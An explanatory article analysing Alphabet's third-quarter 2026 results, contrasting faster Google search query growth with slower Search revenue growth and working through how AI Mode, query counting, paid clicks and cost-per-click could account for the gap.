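# Google search in the third quarter of 2026: faster query growth, slower revenue growth

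## What did Alphabet report about search queries and search revenue?

Search advertising is the largest business of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported that revenue from search advertising in the third quarter, July to September, was 12% higher than a year before. That is healthy growth for a business of that size, but down from 17% in the previous quarter. On the same day, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both companies, told investors that the number of searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave several reasons for the slower revenue growth. One was that searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, had grown strongly and were bringing in less money than other searches.

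### The revenue line

Alphabet does not report revenue from search alone. It reports a line called Search and other, which combines ads on Google's search pages with ads on some of its other properties. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the quarterly filing, in which Alphabet names Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play (the app store). Alphabet reports separate lines for YouTube ads and for Google Network, the ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts these at $11.2 billion and $7.45 billion for the quarter. Search and other was $63.35 billion, more than three times those two lines combined.

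Most search revenue comes from clicks on ads. Advertisers bid to appear beside particular kinds of search, and Google runs an automatic auction when someone makes such a search. The winner usually pays only if the user clicks on the ad. A search for car insurance attracts many bidders and one for the date of a battle may attract none. The same number of searches can therefore bring in very different sums, depending on what people look for and how often they click on ads.

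The "other" in the name makes it hard to tell what a search earns. Alphabet does not publish how much of the line comes from Gmail, Maps and Play, so higher revenue from app-store ads would raise the figure even if nothing had changed in search. The figure is also gross, because Alphabet books traffic acquisition costs as an expense instead of subtracting them from revenue. These costs, which came to $16.4 billion in the quarter, consist of payments to browser makers, phone makers and other partners for sending searches to Google, and the ad income Google shares with sites in its network.

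### Ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Someone who wants running shoes for flat feet can type a few words into an ordinary Google search and get a page of links, with ads labeled "sponsored" above, below or among them. Many such pages now also include an AI Overview, a summary that one of Google's AI models writes from material on the web. It usually appears near the top and links to some of its sources. The list of links and the ads are still there, though the user may have to scroll to reach them.

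AI Mode replaces that page with a written answer that fills the screen, with links in or beside the text and a box underneath for the next question. Each answer takes the earlier questions into account, so our runner can ask which of the shoes cost less than $100, then whether any of those come in a wide fitting. Google sells ads in AI Mode too, but there is no column of links to put them in. According to Pichai, whose remarks Abu-Fadel reported, searches in AI Mode are on average about three times as long as traditional ones, and roughly one in five includes voice, an image or a document.

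Google expanded AI Mode around the world in October 2025, and by July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. He also said that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. One visit can therefore begin with a summary on a results page and end in a conversation. Google's Gemini app, a general AI assistant, is a separate product, which Pichai said had 950 million monthly users in July.

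### The revenue figures

Revenue from "Search and other" was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth had been 17% in the last quarter of 2025, when Pichai still described search as accelerating in *Q4 earnings call*. It was 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Pichai in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and 17% in the second. Growth was last as low as 12% in the second quarter of 2025.

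| Quarter | Revenue a year earlier ($bn) | Growth over the year | Search and other ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 49.39 | 15% | 56.57 |
| Q4 2025 | 54.03 | 17% | 62.9–63.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 50.70 | 19% | 60.1–60.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 54.19 | 17% | 63.1–63.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 56.57 | 12% | 63.35 |

The ranges in the last column are calculated by multiplying revenue from a year earlier by the growth rate. They are ranges because Alphabet's executives give growth in whole percentages, so 17% can mean anything between 16.5% and 17.5%.

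Although revenue growth slowed, Google still took in about $6.8 billion more from Search and other in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue was practically flat compared with the second quarter of 2026, with a change of between -0.5% and 0.4%, depending on the rounding.

That is unusual for the time of year. Between the same two quarters of 2025 revenue had risen from $54.19 billion to $56.57 billion, or 4.4%, and in 2023 and 2024 it had risen by about 3% and 2%. In 2022 it fell by almost 3%, so a weak third quarter is not without precedent. The comparison with 2025 also accounts for the whole drop in the yearly growth rate, as a short calculation shows:

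change from Q2 to Q3 2026 = (change from Q2 to Q3 2025) × (1.12 ÷ 1.17) = 1.044 × 0.957 ≈ 1.00

A yearly growth rate combines four quarterly changes. In the third quarter of 2026, a change of about zero replaced the 4.4% rise from the third quarter of 2025, so the yearly rate fell by five points. For that to happen, revenue only had to stay flat in a quarter when it would normally have risen a little.

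These figures are in dollars, so exchange rates affect them. They also don't measure Alphabet as a whole, which did well by most measures of revenue. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai announced the company's first quarter with revenue above $100 billion. A year later, quarterly revenue was $127.58 billion, up 25%. Most of the increase came from the cloud business, which rents computing power and AI services to other companies and doubled its revenue to $30.71 billion. Search and other fell from about 55% of Alphabet's revenue to just under half in a year, mainly because cloud revenue grew so fast.

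Search revenue was about $1.6 billion below financial analysts' estimates, according to the search columnist Duane Forrester (2026) in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn't Follow*. Citing CNBC, Forrester adds that search revenue also missed estimates in the second quarter. The third-quarter shortfall implies that analysts expected about $64.95 billion, which would have been growth of almost 15%. They had therefore forecast roughly two of the five percentage points by which growth slowed from 17%.

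The miss on search was also larger than the miss on the company's total. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reported for the Associated Press that analysts polled by the data firm FactSet had expected Alphabet's revenue to reach $127.97 billion, only about $0.4 billion above the result. The two sets of estimates may not be quite comparable, but if they are, the rest of Alphabet beat expectations by more than a billion dollars and the shortfall in search more than offset that gain. The shares fell sharply the next day, though search was not the only part of the results that investors had reason to dislike.

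### Pichai's statement on queries

*Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying, "Our AI investments are driving overall Search query growth, including commercial queries." He added that the year-over-year growth rate was the highest in five years. A query is one search request as Google counts it, and Google has not explained how it counts follow-up questions in AI Mode. Commercial queries are searches by people who may be about to buy something, so these are the ones advertisers bid for. The mention of commercial queries matters because nobody would expect much revenue from growth in other queries alone. Pichai gave no percentage for either group, and no total.

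The growth rate of queries reached a five-year high in the third quarter. In retelling, this became the claim that the number of searches had reached a five-year high, which would mean that people had searched more in some earlier year than in 2026. But the number of queries had already set a record well before the third quarter. In April Pichai said that queries were "at an all-time high", and in July he reported that search usage had reached a new peak during the football World Cup.

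Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If a search engine handles 100 queries in one year, 108 in the next and 119 in the year after that, each year sets a record and growth rises from 8% to 10%. If revenue goes from 100 to 117 to 131, each year also sets a record, but growth slows from 17% to 12%. In Alphabet's announcement, queries and revenue both rose, but query growth sped up while revenue growth slowed.

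The evidence for revenue growth is stronger than the evidence for query growth. Alphabet reports "Search and other" revenue in the accounts it files with the American securities regulator, using a definition that allows comparison between quarters. It reported query growth in a remark on a call with investors. The remark is probably true, since a false statement to investors would expose Alphabet to lawsuits and regulatory action. But a company can choose which comparisons it offers, and "the highest in five years" could describe growth of either 6% or 20%. Growth may also have been faster in 2021 or earlier.

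Pichai credited AI with the growth, as he had in July, when he said that AI Mode was causing an "incremental increase" in queries, meaning searches that people would not otherwise have made. This is plausible, because a tool that accepts long questions and photographs should draw some questions that nobody would have typed into a search box before. But Alphabet did not break down the growth by product, as Abu-Fadel points out, so an outsider cannot tell how much came from AI Mode, AI Overviews or something unrelated to either.

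### Duane Forrester's article

Forrester, who previously worked at Microsoft on Bing's tools for website owners, published his article on 1 November in Duane Forrester Decodes, his newsletter about search and AI. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work to get websites noticed in search results, ran the same article in his regular column on 5 November. The article became a common reference for the contrast between query growth and revenue growth.

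The title's claim that queries "hit a five-year high" is a common mistake and isn't true in any useful sense. The first sentence of the text is correct that query growth was the fastest in five years. "Search revenue didn't follow" also needs a generous reading, because revenue grew by 12%, though its growth did not speed up as query growth did.

Forrester's article mainly argues that the third quarter of 2026 brought better evidence on whether AI answers hurt the search business, though it didn't settle the question. He says people had argued about this for two years using numbers inferred from click studies, user panels and samples of website traffic, many of them from firms with something to sell. In the third quarter the effect appeared in Google's own revenue, and a Google executive named AI Mode as one of the causes. Forrester says the other causes Google gave will pass, but the effect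 of AI Mode will grow for as long as people use it more and it earns less.

He is right that something changed, but Alphabet counted only part of it. It reported the $63.35 billion but not how much of that came from AI Mode. The new evidence is Schindler's admission that AI Mode earns less. Google has every reason to tell investors that AI is good for search, and has told them so each quarter, so an executive who volunteers the opposite is worth believing. His remark is fairly strong evidence that AI Mode reduces revenue, but he did not put a figure on the loss, and he named exchange rates, not AI Mode, as the largest single cause of the slowdown.

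Forrester discloses near the top of the article that he is not a neutral observer, because his own business tracks how visible its customers are in what AI tools write. His company does better when businesses believe that their customers are moving to AI answers for good, which is close to what the article argues. His revenue figures agree with those from Alphabet and the news agencies, so his interest is little reason to distrust them. It is more of a reason to be careful with his division of the causes into passing ones and a lasting one, because that division is a forecast.

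## What does Google count as a query, and how fast are queries growing?

Google has not published a rule for counting queries, and it seldom gives a total. In March 2025 it said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 14 billion a day. According to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, its previous total dated from 2016, when Google confirmed that it was safe to assume at least 2 trillion.

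Both figures are minimums, so they give only a rough idea of growth. If they were exact, queries grew by about 11% a year between 2016 and 2025. If the true number in 2016 was instead 3 trillion, growth was about 6% a year.

### What Google has said about growth

Since March 2025 Google has often said that queries are growing, but it has not given a percentage. In a 2025 statement about press reports on search traffic, Google said that total queries were rising, including those from Apple devices. That August Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were searching more than ever. According to Gadget Hacks' *Google Search Queries All Time High*, Pichai then said that query growth had increased in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because of AI. Queries reached a record high in the first quarter of 2026, and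 in October Pichai said that query growth was the fastest in five years.

The statements about the growth rate are more informative than the records. If query growth had already picked up in the third quarter of 2025, then queries grew even faster in the third quarter of 2026, and from a higher base.

Google has published one relevant percentage. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it compared users who saw AI Overviews with users who did not, and found that in large markets such as the US and India, AI Overviews raised usage by more than 10% for the kinds of query on which they appear. This is better evidence than a record high because both groups were using Google at the same time. However, Google ran the experiment itself, and the result does not cover AI Mode or queries that get no AI Overview.

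### The comparison with the past five years

Pichai compared yearly query growth in the third quarter of 2026 with growth in earlier quarters, back to about the autumn of 2021. He would presumably have named a longer period if he could, so queries probably grew at least as fast at some point in 2021.

Growth rates for 2021 compare a recovery with a slump, because the pandemic had disrupted travel, shopping and advertising in 2020. Alphabet's search revenue, for example, was 44% higher in the third quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The 2026 figure may not have matched 2021's, but nobody would expect Google to match such a year in normal times.

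Worldwide query growth may have been slow in the years after 2021, in which case a modest rate in 2026 would be enough for a five-year high. Graphite's *Five Percent* cites estimates by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, that US visits to Google Search fell 6%, from 15.3 billion in January 2021 to 14.4 billion in January 2024. These estimates are only indirect evidence about worldwide queries, because they cover one market and a single visit can include several searches.

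### How the count can change when people's needs don't

The runner who wants shoes for flat feet might make three ordinary searches, for suitable models, prices and shops that stock wide fittings. In AI Mode, she could ask for all of this in one long question, or start with a short question and send four more prompts in the same conversation. A prompt is anything a user types, says or uploads to an AI. How many queries this conversation makes depends on whether Google counts prompts or whole conversations.

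| How the runner searches | Queries if every prompt counts | Queries if a conversation counts once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three ordinary searches | 3 | 3 |
| One long question in AI Mode | 1 | 1 |
| Five prompts in AI Mode | 5 | 1 |

This affects the total too. Suppose people have 100 such tasks and make three ordinary searches for each, or 300 queries. Ten of the tasks then move to AI Mode, leaving 270 ordinary searches, but people are still looking for the same things as before. If each of the ten takes five prompts and every prompt counts, the total rises by about 7%, to 320. If each takes one long question, the total falls by about 7%, to 280.

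Google's descriptions of AI Mode suggest that it could both lower and raise the query count. In *AI features and your website*, a guide for website owners, Google says that people can ask AI Mode questions that "might have previously taken multiple searches", which would lower the count. Follow-up questions would raise it if Google counts them.

The total behind Pichai's statement probably includes follow-up questions. Google's help pages for Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in, describe a follow-up question in AI Mode as "essentially performing a new query", as Search Engine Land reports. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* describes a site owner who found "yes" and "yes go on" among the searches that had led to her site. Google's May 2026 report *How people are using AI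 Mode in the U.S.* also uses "follow-up queries" for anything a user asks after the first question in a conversation. None of this proves that Pichai's total includes follow-ups, but it would be strange for Google to call them queries everywhere else and leave them out there.

These replies have become much more common. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* classified queries for 155 websites from June 2025 to September 2026 and found that replies typed to an AI had grown 21-fold. The starting number was presumably tiny, because AI Mode had only just opened to the public in the US. GSC Wizard also sells a tool for analyzing this kind of data. Google reports that follow-up queries in the US grew by more than 40% a month on average, a rate that would nearly triple them every quarter.

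AI Mode also runs searches of its own. It splits a question into parts and searches for each one, which Google calls query fan-out. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, has described a single request turning into hundreds or even thousands of these background searches, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade site about online advertising. Google almost certainly leaves them out of its total. If only 5% of queries went to AI Mode and each set off ten background searches, counting them would raise the total by half, and Pichai would have announced much faster growth.

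Image and voice searches are harder to count. Someone who photographs a shoe and then types "cheaper?" could be making one query or two. Users can also hold a spoken conversation with Search while pointing a camera at things, and Google has not said how it counts queries in such a conversation.

Google's total probably includes queries in Lens, its tool for searching with a camera or picture, but this isn't certain. Google reports more than 25 billion Lens queries a month, which would be about 6% of a total of 5 trillion a year. In 2025 it said that Lens was growing by 65% a year. If Lens grew that fast to reach 25 billion, its monthly queries rose by about 10 billion in a year. That would add more than two percentage points to the growth of all queries if the total includes Lens.

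### Longer questions, and questions without text

Google often says that people now ask longer questions. In its May report, it gave the same threefold figure for the length of AI Mode queries as Pichai did in October, and said that more than one in six AI Mode searches used something other than text. Both figures are for the US.

Google soon broadened its wording. In *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, the blog post that introduced the report, Mohan (2026) still referred to AI Mode in the claim about length but wrote that one in six "searches in the U.S." used voice or images. On 28 October, Shivani Mohan, who leads research on user behavior at Google Search, told advertisers on a Google podcast that query length "has increased 3x" and that one in every six searches was multimodal, meaning that it used voice, images or video. In *Google tells advertisers AI search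 queries now run 3x longer*, an article for PPC Land, Rijo (2026) compared these remarks with the May report and found that she had given no country, period or baseline.

If AI Mode handles 7% of searches and its queries are three times as long as others, it raises the average length of all searches by 14%. The one in six AI Mode searches that use voice or images would be about 1% of all searches, though people also use voice and images outside AI Mode.

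In *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, Kerhoas (2026) examined more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries in the reports that Google gives advertisers. Kerhoas attributes this to gaps in the reports, but a 14% change in average query length would also be hard to spot. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against Google's figure for AI Mode.

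### How much searching happens in AI Mode?

AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users in late 2025 and more than a billion monthly users by May 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens AI Mode once in a month counts as a monthly user. Google also said in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since the launch a year earlier. That is at least a 16-fold increase over four quarters, but Google did not give the starting number.

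Early outside estimates of AI Mode's share of searches were very low. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* describes an experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues with 1,100 American users of Google's Chrome browser. Before the experiment began, in March, these people used AI Mode for 0.6% of their searches. Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the share was 6.8% by October in Similarweb's dataset. The two samples differ, so the share may not have grown elevenfold in seven months. Search Engine Journal's *The State Of Search In 2026* (2026) reported that AI Mode use had leveled off by the second quarter, citing data from Datos, which records the browsing of a large panel of users.

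Similarweb's estimates also don't fit easily with Google's. Drecksler (2026) reports that Similarweb counted 126 million visits to AI Mode in June 2025 and 279 million in May 2026. A billion monthly users cannot make only 279 million visits a month, so Similarweb must have counted something narrower, such as visits from one country or from web browsers. Its estimate of the share of searches, 6.8%, may have similar limits, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication than as Google's worldwide figure.

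Still, a share of that size would be enough to affect total growth. If AI Mode's share was close to zero a year earlier and the number of ordinary searches stayed the same, AI Mode's rise to 6.8% of all queries would have increased the total by about 7%.

Goodwin also reports that the average number of prompts per AI Mode session had more than doubled since January. If Similarweb counts each prompt as a search, at least half of AI Mode's share in October came from sessions getting longer. In the example, that would be between three and four of the seven percentage points. The number of prompts would rise whether people were finding AI Mode useful and asking things they would never have searched for, splitting one request into more pieces, or correcting answers that missed the point.

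In their experiment, Wang and colleagues sent nearly all of one group's searches to AI Mode for a week. The average number of daily search sessions fell by 0.92 from 4.0, while the average session became 0.43 minutes longer. People would have had to make about 30% more queries per session to keep their total from falling. I doubt, therefore, that moving to AI Mode always raises the number of queries, though people who choose AI Mode may use it differently from those who are forced into it.

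### Fewer searches per person, more searches in total

Some outside data seem to contradict Google's account of growth. Datos and SparkToro, an audience research firm, found that Google searches per user on American desktop computers fell by nearly 20% in the year to late 2025. In the EU and UK they fell by only 2% to 3%, according to PPC Land.

The size of the American fall depends on the months compared. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*, based on a webinar about the same research, gives 120.74 searches per user in October 2024 and 103 in October 2025, a fall of 15%. It attributes the higher 2024 figure to interest in the presidential election and describes about 100 searches a month as historically normal. On that reading, searches were returning to their usual level rather than starting a steady decline.

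A minority of heavy users also raises the average number of searches per person. In 2024 American desktop users made an average of 126 Google searches a month, but the median was 53, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *1/3rd Don't Use Google Search (Web) All That Much* (2025). If the heavy users took some of their questions to a chatbot, the average could fall sharply while most people searched as much as before.

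The evidence that chatbots have this effect is mixed. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied American desktop browsing while OpenAI was introducing web search in ChatGPT. Households made fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo after they started using ChatGPT. But when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to people without accounts, existing users turned to ChatGPT more often, and their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change. Searches did fall among households that had searched little before, which does not fit the idea that heavy searchers are the ones leaving.

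Even a real fall in searches per desktop user is compatible with growth in the total. Datos measured desktops, while phones account for about two-thirds of Google searches. If desktop searches fell by 20% and phone searches rose by 20%, the total would still grow by about 7%:

(1/3 × 0.80) + (2/3 × 1.20) = 1.07

The total also grows when more people use Google, even if each of them searches less, and growth in India or Brazil does not show up in American data. A panel that counts only results pages may also miss follow-up questions in AI Mode. The 20% fall ended in late 2025, before most of the year Pichai was describing, so the fall and the five-year high in growth happened mostly in different months.

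## Did Google earn less per query?

Google may have earned less per query than a year earlier, but people outside the company can't be sure because it has not published the growth rate of queries. Search revenue grew by 12%, so revenue per query fell only if queries grew by more than that. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue growth slowed while query growth, according to Pichai, did not. Revenue per query must therefore have been rising more slowly than in the second quarter, or falling faster.

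### How a query becomes revenue

Advertisers in Google's auctions bid on keywords, the words or phrases they want their ads to appear for, and usually pay only when someone clicks. According to WordStream (2022), which sells advertising software, each advertising account can enter only one ad in an auction.

The highest bid doesn't always win, because Google earns nothing from an ad that people ignore. Suppose two shops want to reach the runner with flat feet. Shop A bids $3 a click, and Google expects 2% of the people who see its ad to click on it. Shop B bids $2, and Google expects 4%. Showing A's ad is worth 6 cents to Google on average and showing B's is worth 8 cents, so B wins. In the simplest kind of auction, B then pays only what it needs to match A, which is $1.50 a click, since 4% of $1.50 is also 6 cents.

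In the real auction, six factors determine whether and when an ad appears, according to Google's help page. Google also says there that an advertiser whose ad is far ahead of its nearest rival may pay more per click in return for being surer to win. Still, the example shows why prices depend on competition. If shop A dropped out, shop B could win while paying less, and Google would earn less from the same search and click.

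Most Google searches earn nothing because they show no ads. *How Does Google Make Money*, a copy of a court filing from the US antitrust case against Google, quotes a January 2020 Google document that put the share of queries without ads at about 80%. Ads appear mainly on commercial queries, and which queries are commercial changes with the time of year. A witness from Neeva, a rival search engine, said that political queries also become commercial before an election.

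Average revenue per query is therefore the product of three numbers:

revenue per query = ad coverage × paid clicks per query with ads × cost-per-click

Ad coverage is the share of queries on which Google shows at least one ad. Paid clicks per query with ads is the average number of ad clicks on those queries, and cost-per-click is the average price advertisers pay for each click. The formula leaves out ads that advertisers don't pay for by the click, but most search revenue comes from clicks.

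A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. More than 5 trillion searches a year, the total that Google gave in 2025, is more than 1.25 trillion a quarter. If the total is no lower now, $63.35 billion of revenue comes to at most about 5 cents per query. The true figure is lower, because some of the revenue came from Gmail, Maps and Play and because queries have grown since. One set of numbers that would produce 5 cents is ads on 20% of queries, one paid click for every eight of those queries, and a price of $2 a click:

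0.20 × 0.125 × $2 = $0.05

Only the 20% has a source, and it is more than six years old. The other two numbers are invented, but the example shows that Google can lose revenue per query in several ways. A fall in ad coverage from 20% to 19% would reduce revenue per query by 5%, and so would a fall in the average price from $2 to $1.90.

Alphabet does not publish ad coverage or the number of paid clicks per query, but its quarterly filings include the yearly change in total paid clicks and in cost-per-click.

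### Clicks slowed, but prices did not

Paid clicks rose 8% and cost-per-click rose 4% in the third quarter, according to the filing that Rijo reports. Over the first nine months of the year, paid clicks rose 11% and cost-per-click rose 4%. The nine-month figures include the third quarter, so comparing the two periods understates how sharply growth in clicks slowed. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported a 13% rise in paid clicks and a 3% rise in cost-per-click.

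Click revenue is the number of clicks times the average price per click, so multiplying the growth in each should give roughly the growth in revenue. For the third quarter, 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or growth of about 12%. The figures for the other periods also fit this calculation.

| Period | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | The two combined | Search and other revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
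| First half of 2026 | +13% | +4% | +17.5% | +17.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +13% | +3% | +16.4% | +16.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12.3% | +12.0% |
| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | +4% | +15.4% | +15.8% |

Rounding alone could explain the gaps between the last two columns. The second-quarter filing gives that quarter's exact revenue, $63.27 billion, so search revenue rose about 0.1% from the second quarter to the third.

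Revenue growth therefore slowed because growth in clicks fell by about five percentage points. Growth in the average cost-per-click rose by about one point. Even allowing for rounding, cost-per-click grew at least as fast in the third quarter as in the second, because a reported 3% is at most 3.5% and a reported 4% is at least 3.5%.

Schindler named exchange rates as the largest single cause of the slowdown, but the figures for clicks and prices don't fit that explanation well. Exchange rates change the dollar price of a click paid for in yen, but they don't directly affect the number of clicks. If only exchange rates had changed, clicks would have grown as fast as before and the average price more slowly. Alphabet instead reported slower growth in clicks and faster growth in the average price.

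Schindler could still be right. Forrester estimates that currency explains one or two of the five points by which search growth slowed. If so, prices in local currencies must have grown two or three points faster than before, and exchange rates hid part of that increase. Click growth may have fallen for several reasons, each with a smaller effect than exchange rates. But some of them must have reduced clicks, and their combined effect must have been large.

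The 4% rise in the average price is also hard to interpret, because the average covers a different set of clicks each year. Suppose advertisers buy 50 clicks at $1 and 50 at $3, an average of $2. If ten of the $1 clicks disappear, the average rises to $2.11, even though the price of each remaining click is unchanged. A loss of cheap clicks could therefore look like a rise in prices. It would also mean that Google lost less revenue than the fall in clicks suggests.

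For the same reason, the average is a poor guide to what any one business pays. *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%* (Jarboe, 2026) compares it with one advertiser's claim that costs tripled. Both can be true, since Google runs separate auctions for a divorce lawyer in one city and a shoe shop in another.

The paid-click count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so the slowdown may not have happened entirely in search. Alphabet does not disclose how many clicks come from those products. If they accounted for 10% of paid clicks and their growth fell from 13% to zero, total click growth would fall by only 1.3 points. To explain most of the drop, they would have to account for a large share of all clicks, or their clicks would have to have fallen sharply. Either is possible, but a slowdown in search is more likely.

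Alphabet also says that it periodically updates how it counts paid clicks. An update could raise or lower the reported growth in clicks without any change in how people use ads. It would not affect the 12% growth in revenue, so a method that understated click growth would overstate growth in the average price by about the same amount.

Alphabet says changes in the number of search queries are one driver of paid clicks. If ad coverage and people's willingness to click on ads had not changed, clicks would have grown at the same rate as queries. Instead, query growth sped up while click growth slowed by more than a third.

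### How fast would queries have to grow?

Revenue grew 12% in the third quarter and paid clicks grew 8%. Revenue per query therefore fell if queries grew more than 12%, and paid clicks per query fell if queries grew more than 8%.

| Growth in queries over the year | Change in revenue per query | Change in paid clicks per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +6.7% | +2.9% |
| 10% | +1.8% | −1.8% |
| 15% | −2.6% | −6.1% |
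| 20% | −6.7% | −10.0% |

The second column is 1.12 divided by one plus the growth in queries, so for 15% it is 1.12 ÷ 1.15 = 0.974. The third column uses 1.08 instead of 1.12. If queries grew by between 8% and 12%, people clicked on fewer ads per query than a year earlier, but higher prices made up for it.

Pichai's description of query growth as the "highest in five years" is consistent with every row of the table. The totals Google has occasionally published suggest that queries grew by roughly 6% to 11% a year between 2016 and 2025. If recent growth had been near the bottom of that range, queries could have grown at their fastest rate in five years and still grown more slowly than revenue. If it had been near the top, a small acceleration would have reduced revenue per query.

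AI Mode makes query growth above 12% easier to reach. Similarweb puts it at 6.8% of searches. If its share was almost nothing a year earlier, ordinary searches needed to grow by only about 4.4% for total queries to grow by 12%. That is a modest rate for a search engine that is still gaining users in many countries. But the 6.8% is only a rough indication, and AI Mode already had some users in the autumn of 2025, so a fall in revenue per query is plausible but not established.

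The evidence doesn't show whether Google earned more or less per search than a year before. Query growth sped up and revenue growth slowed down, but that is not enough to tell which rate was higher.

### A lower bound on the slowdown

The same two rates do say something about the change from one quarter to the next. Growth is easier to handle here as a factor, so that a rise of 12% is 1.12 and a fall of 4% is 0.96. In any quarter, the yearly growth factor of revenue per query is the growth factor of revenue divided by that of queries. Comparing the third quarter with the second gives:

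change in the growth factor of revenue per query = (1.12 ÷ 1.17) × (Q2 query growth factor ÷ Q3 query growth factor)

The first part is about 0.96. The second part is unknown, but it is at most 1 if queries grew at least as fast in the third quarter as in the second. They did if Pichai's statement is true, because the second quarter of 2026 is within the five years he described. In that case, the yearly growth factor of revenue per query fell by at least 4%, and by more if query growth sped up.

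Two examples with invented rates of query growth illustrate the bound. If queries grew by 10% in both quarters, revenue per query rose 6.1% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 1.8% in the third. If query growth instead increased from 10% to 15%, revenue per query rose 6.1% in the second quarter and fell 2.6% in the third. Year-on-year growth in revenue per query declined in both examples, but Google earned less per query than a year earlier only in the second example.

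The bound is therefore compatible with rising revenue per query. If Google had been earning 10% more from each query and now earns 5% more, that would be a slowdown of more than 4%.

Rounding makes little difference. On their own, the rounded growth rates of 12% for revenue and 17% for queries imply that revenue per query fell by between 3.4% and 5.1%. Alphabet's revenue in dollars narrows this to 4.1%.

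Exchange rates matter more, because they change revenue in dollars but not the number of queries. Removing the one or two points of growth that Forrester attributes to currency lowers the bound to between 2.4% and 3.2%. Google does not publish a constant-currency figure for search, so this range relies on an estimate for the whole company. If search was much more exposed to exchange rates than Alphabet's other businesses, the bound would be lower still.

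Exchange rates don't affect the count of paid clicks. Dividing 1.08 by 1.13 gives 0.956, so the yearly growth factor of paid clicks per query fell by at least 4.4%, or at least 3.6% if the figures were rounded in the way most favorable to Google. This is stronger evidence than the bound on revenue. It implies that Google showed ads on a smaller share of queries, or that people clicked less often on the ads they saw, than the second quarter's growth would have suggested. The filings do not separate these two effects.

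Both bounds assume that Google counted queries the same way throughout. If it had counted each conversation once until July and then started counting every follow-up question, reported query growth would have jumped, and paid clicks per query and revenue per query would have dropped, with no change in what people did or what advertisers paid. The recent merging of AI Overviews and AI Mode could have altered the count. Google has not announced a new counting rule, and a chief executive comparing five years of growth should be using one consistent measure, but outsiders cannot check this.

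Even if the rule for counting queries stays the same, the number of queries a person uses for the same task can change. If the runner makes three ordinary searches and clicks on one ad for $1.50, Google earns 50 cents per query. If she instead sends five prompts in AI Mode and clicks on the same ad at the same price, Google still earns $1.50, but that is only 30 cents per query, provided that every prompt counts as a query. Part of any fall in revenue per query may come from longer conversations, and that part does not reduce Google's total revenue.

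Both bounds also assume that a slump in Gmail, Maps and Play did not cause the drop by itself.

### A lower average need not mean lost revenue

AI Mode can lower revenue per query whether it makes money for Google or loses it. Suppose people make 100 ordinary queries, each earning Google 1 unit of revenue. They then make 10 queries in AI Mode, each earning 0.5.

If nobody would have made those ten AI Mode queries otherwise, they are added queries, and Google now has 110 queries and revenue of 105, a gain of 5. If each takes the place of an ordinary search, they are replacement queries, and Google has 90 ordinary queries, 10 in AI Mode and revenue of 95, a loss of 5. Revenue per query falls by about 5% in both cases.

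One AI Mode query may replace more or less than one ordinary search. If people send five prompts where they used to make three searches, ten AI Mode queries replace six ordinary ones. If they instead combine three searches into one long question, ten replace thirty.

| What the ten AI Mode queries replace | All queries | Revenue | Revenue per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 110 | 105 | 0.955 |
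| Six ordinary queries | 104 | 99 | 0.952 |
| Ten ordinary queries | 100 | 95 | 0.950 |
| Thirty ordinary queries | 80 | 75 | 0.938 |

Revenue per query is almost the same in all four rows, while revenue ranges from a 5% gain to a 25% loss. An investor who knew only that revenue per query had fallen by 5% would therefore know very little about how AI Mode was affecting the business. The total number of queries is more informative. It falls by a fifth in the last row, which is hard to reconcile with the fastest query growth in five years unless something else was adding queries rapidly.

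The examples assume that every ordinary query earns the same, but most earn nothing and a minority earn a lot. Suppose that of the 100 ordinary queries, 80 show no ads and the other 20 earn 5 each. If ten queries about the dates of battles move to AI Mode, Google loses no ad revenue, because no advertisers were bidding on them. If ten searches for car insurance move and earn 0.5 each in AI Mode, Google loses 50 and gets back 5.

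AI Mode reduces revenue only where it replaces searches that would have earned more. An added query that earns just a tenth of a cent can't lower revenue, though it may cost Google more than that in computing, which would reduce profit. The replaced searches include ones that people would have made later. If an AI Mode answer on Monday settles which shoes a runner will buy, she may never make the search on Thursday on which she would have clicked an ad.

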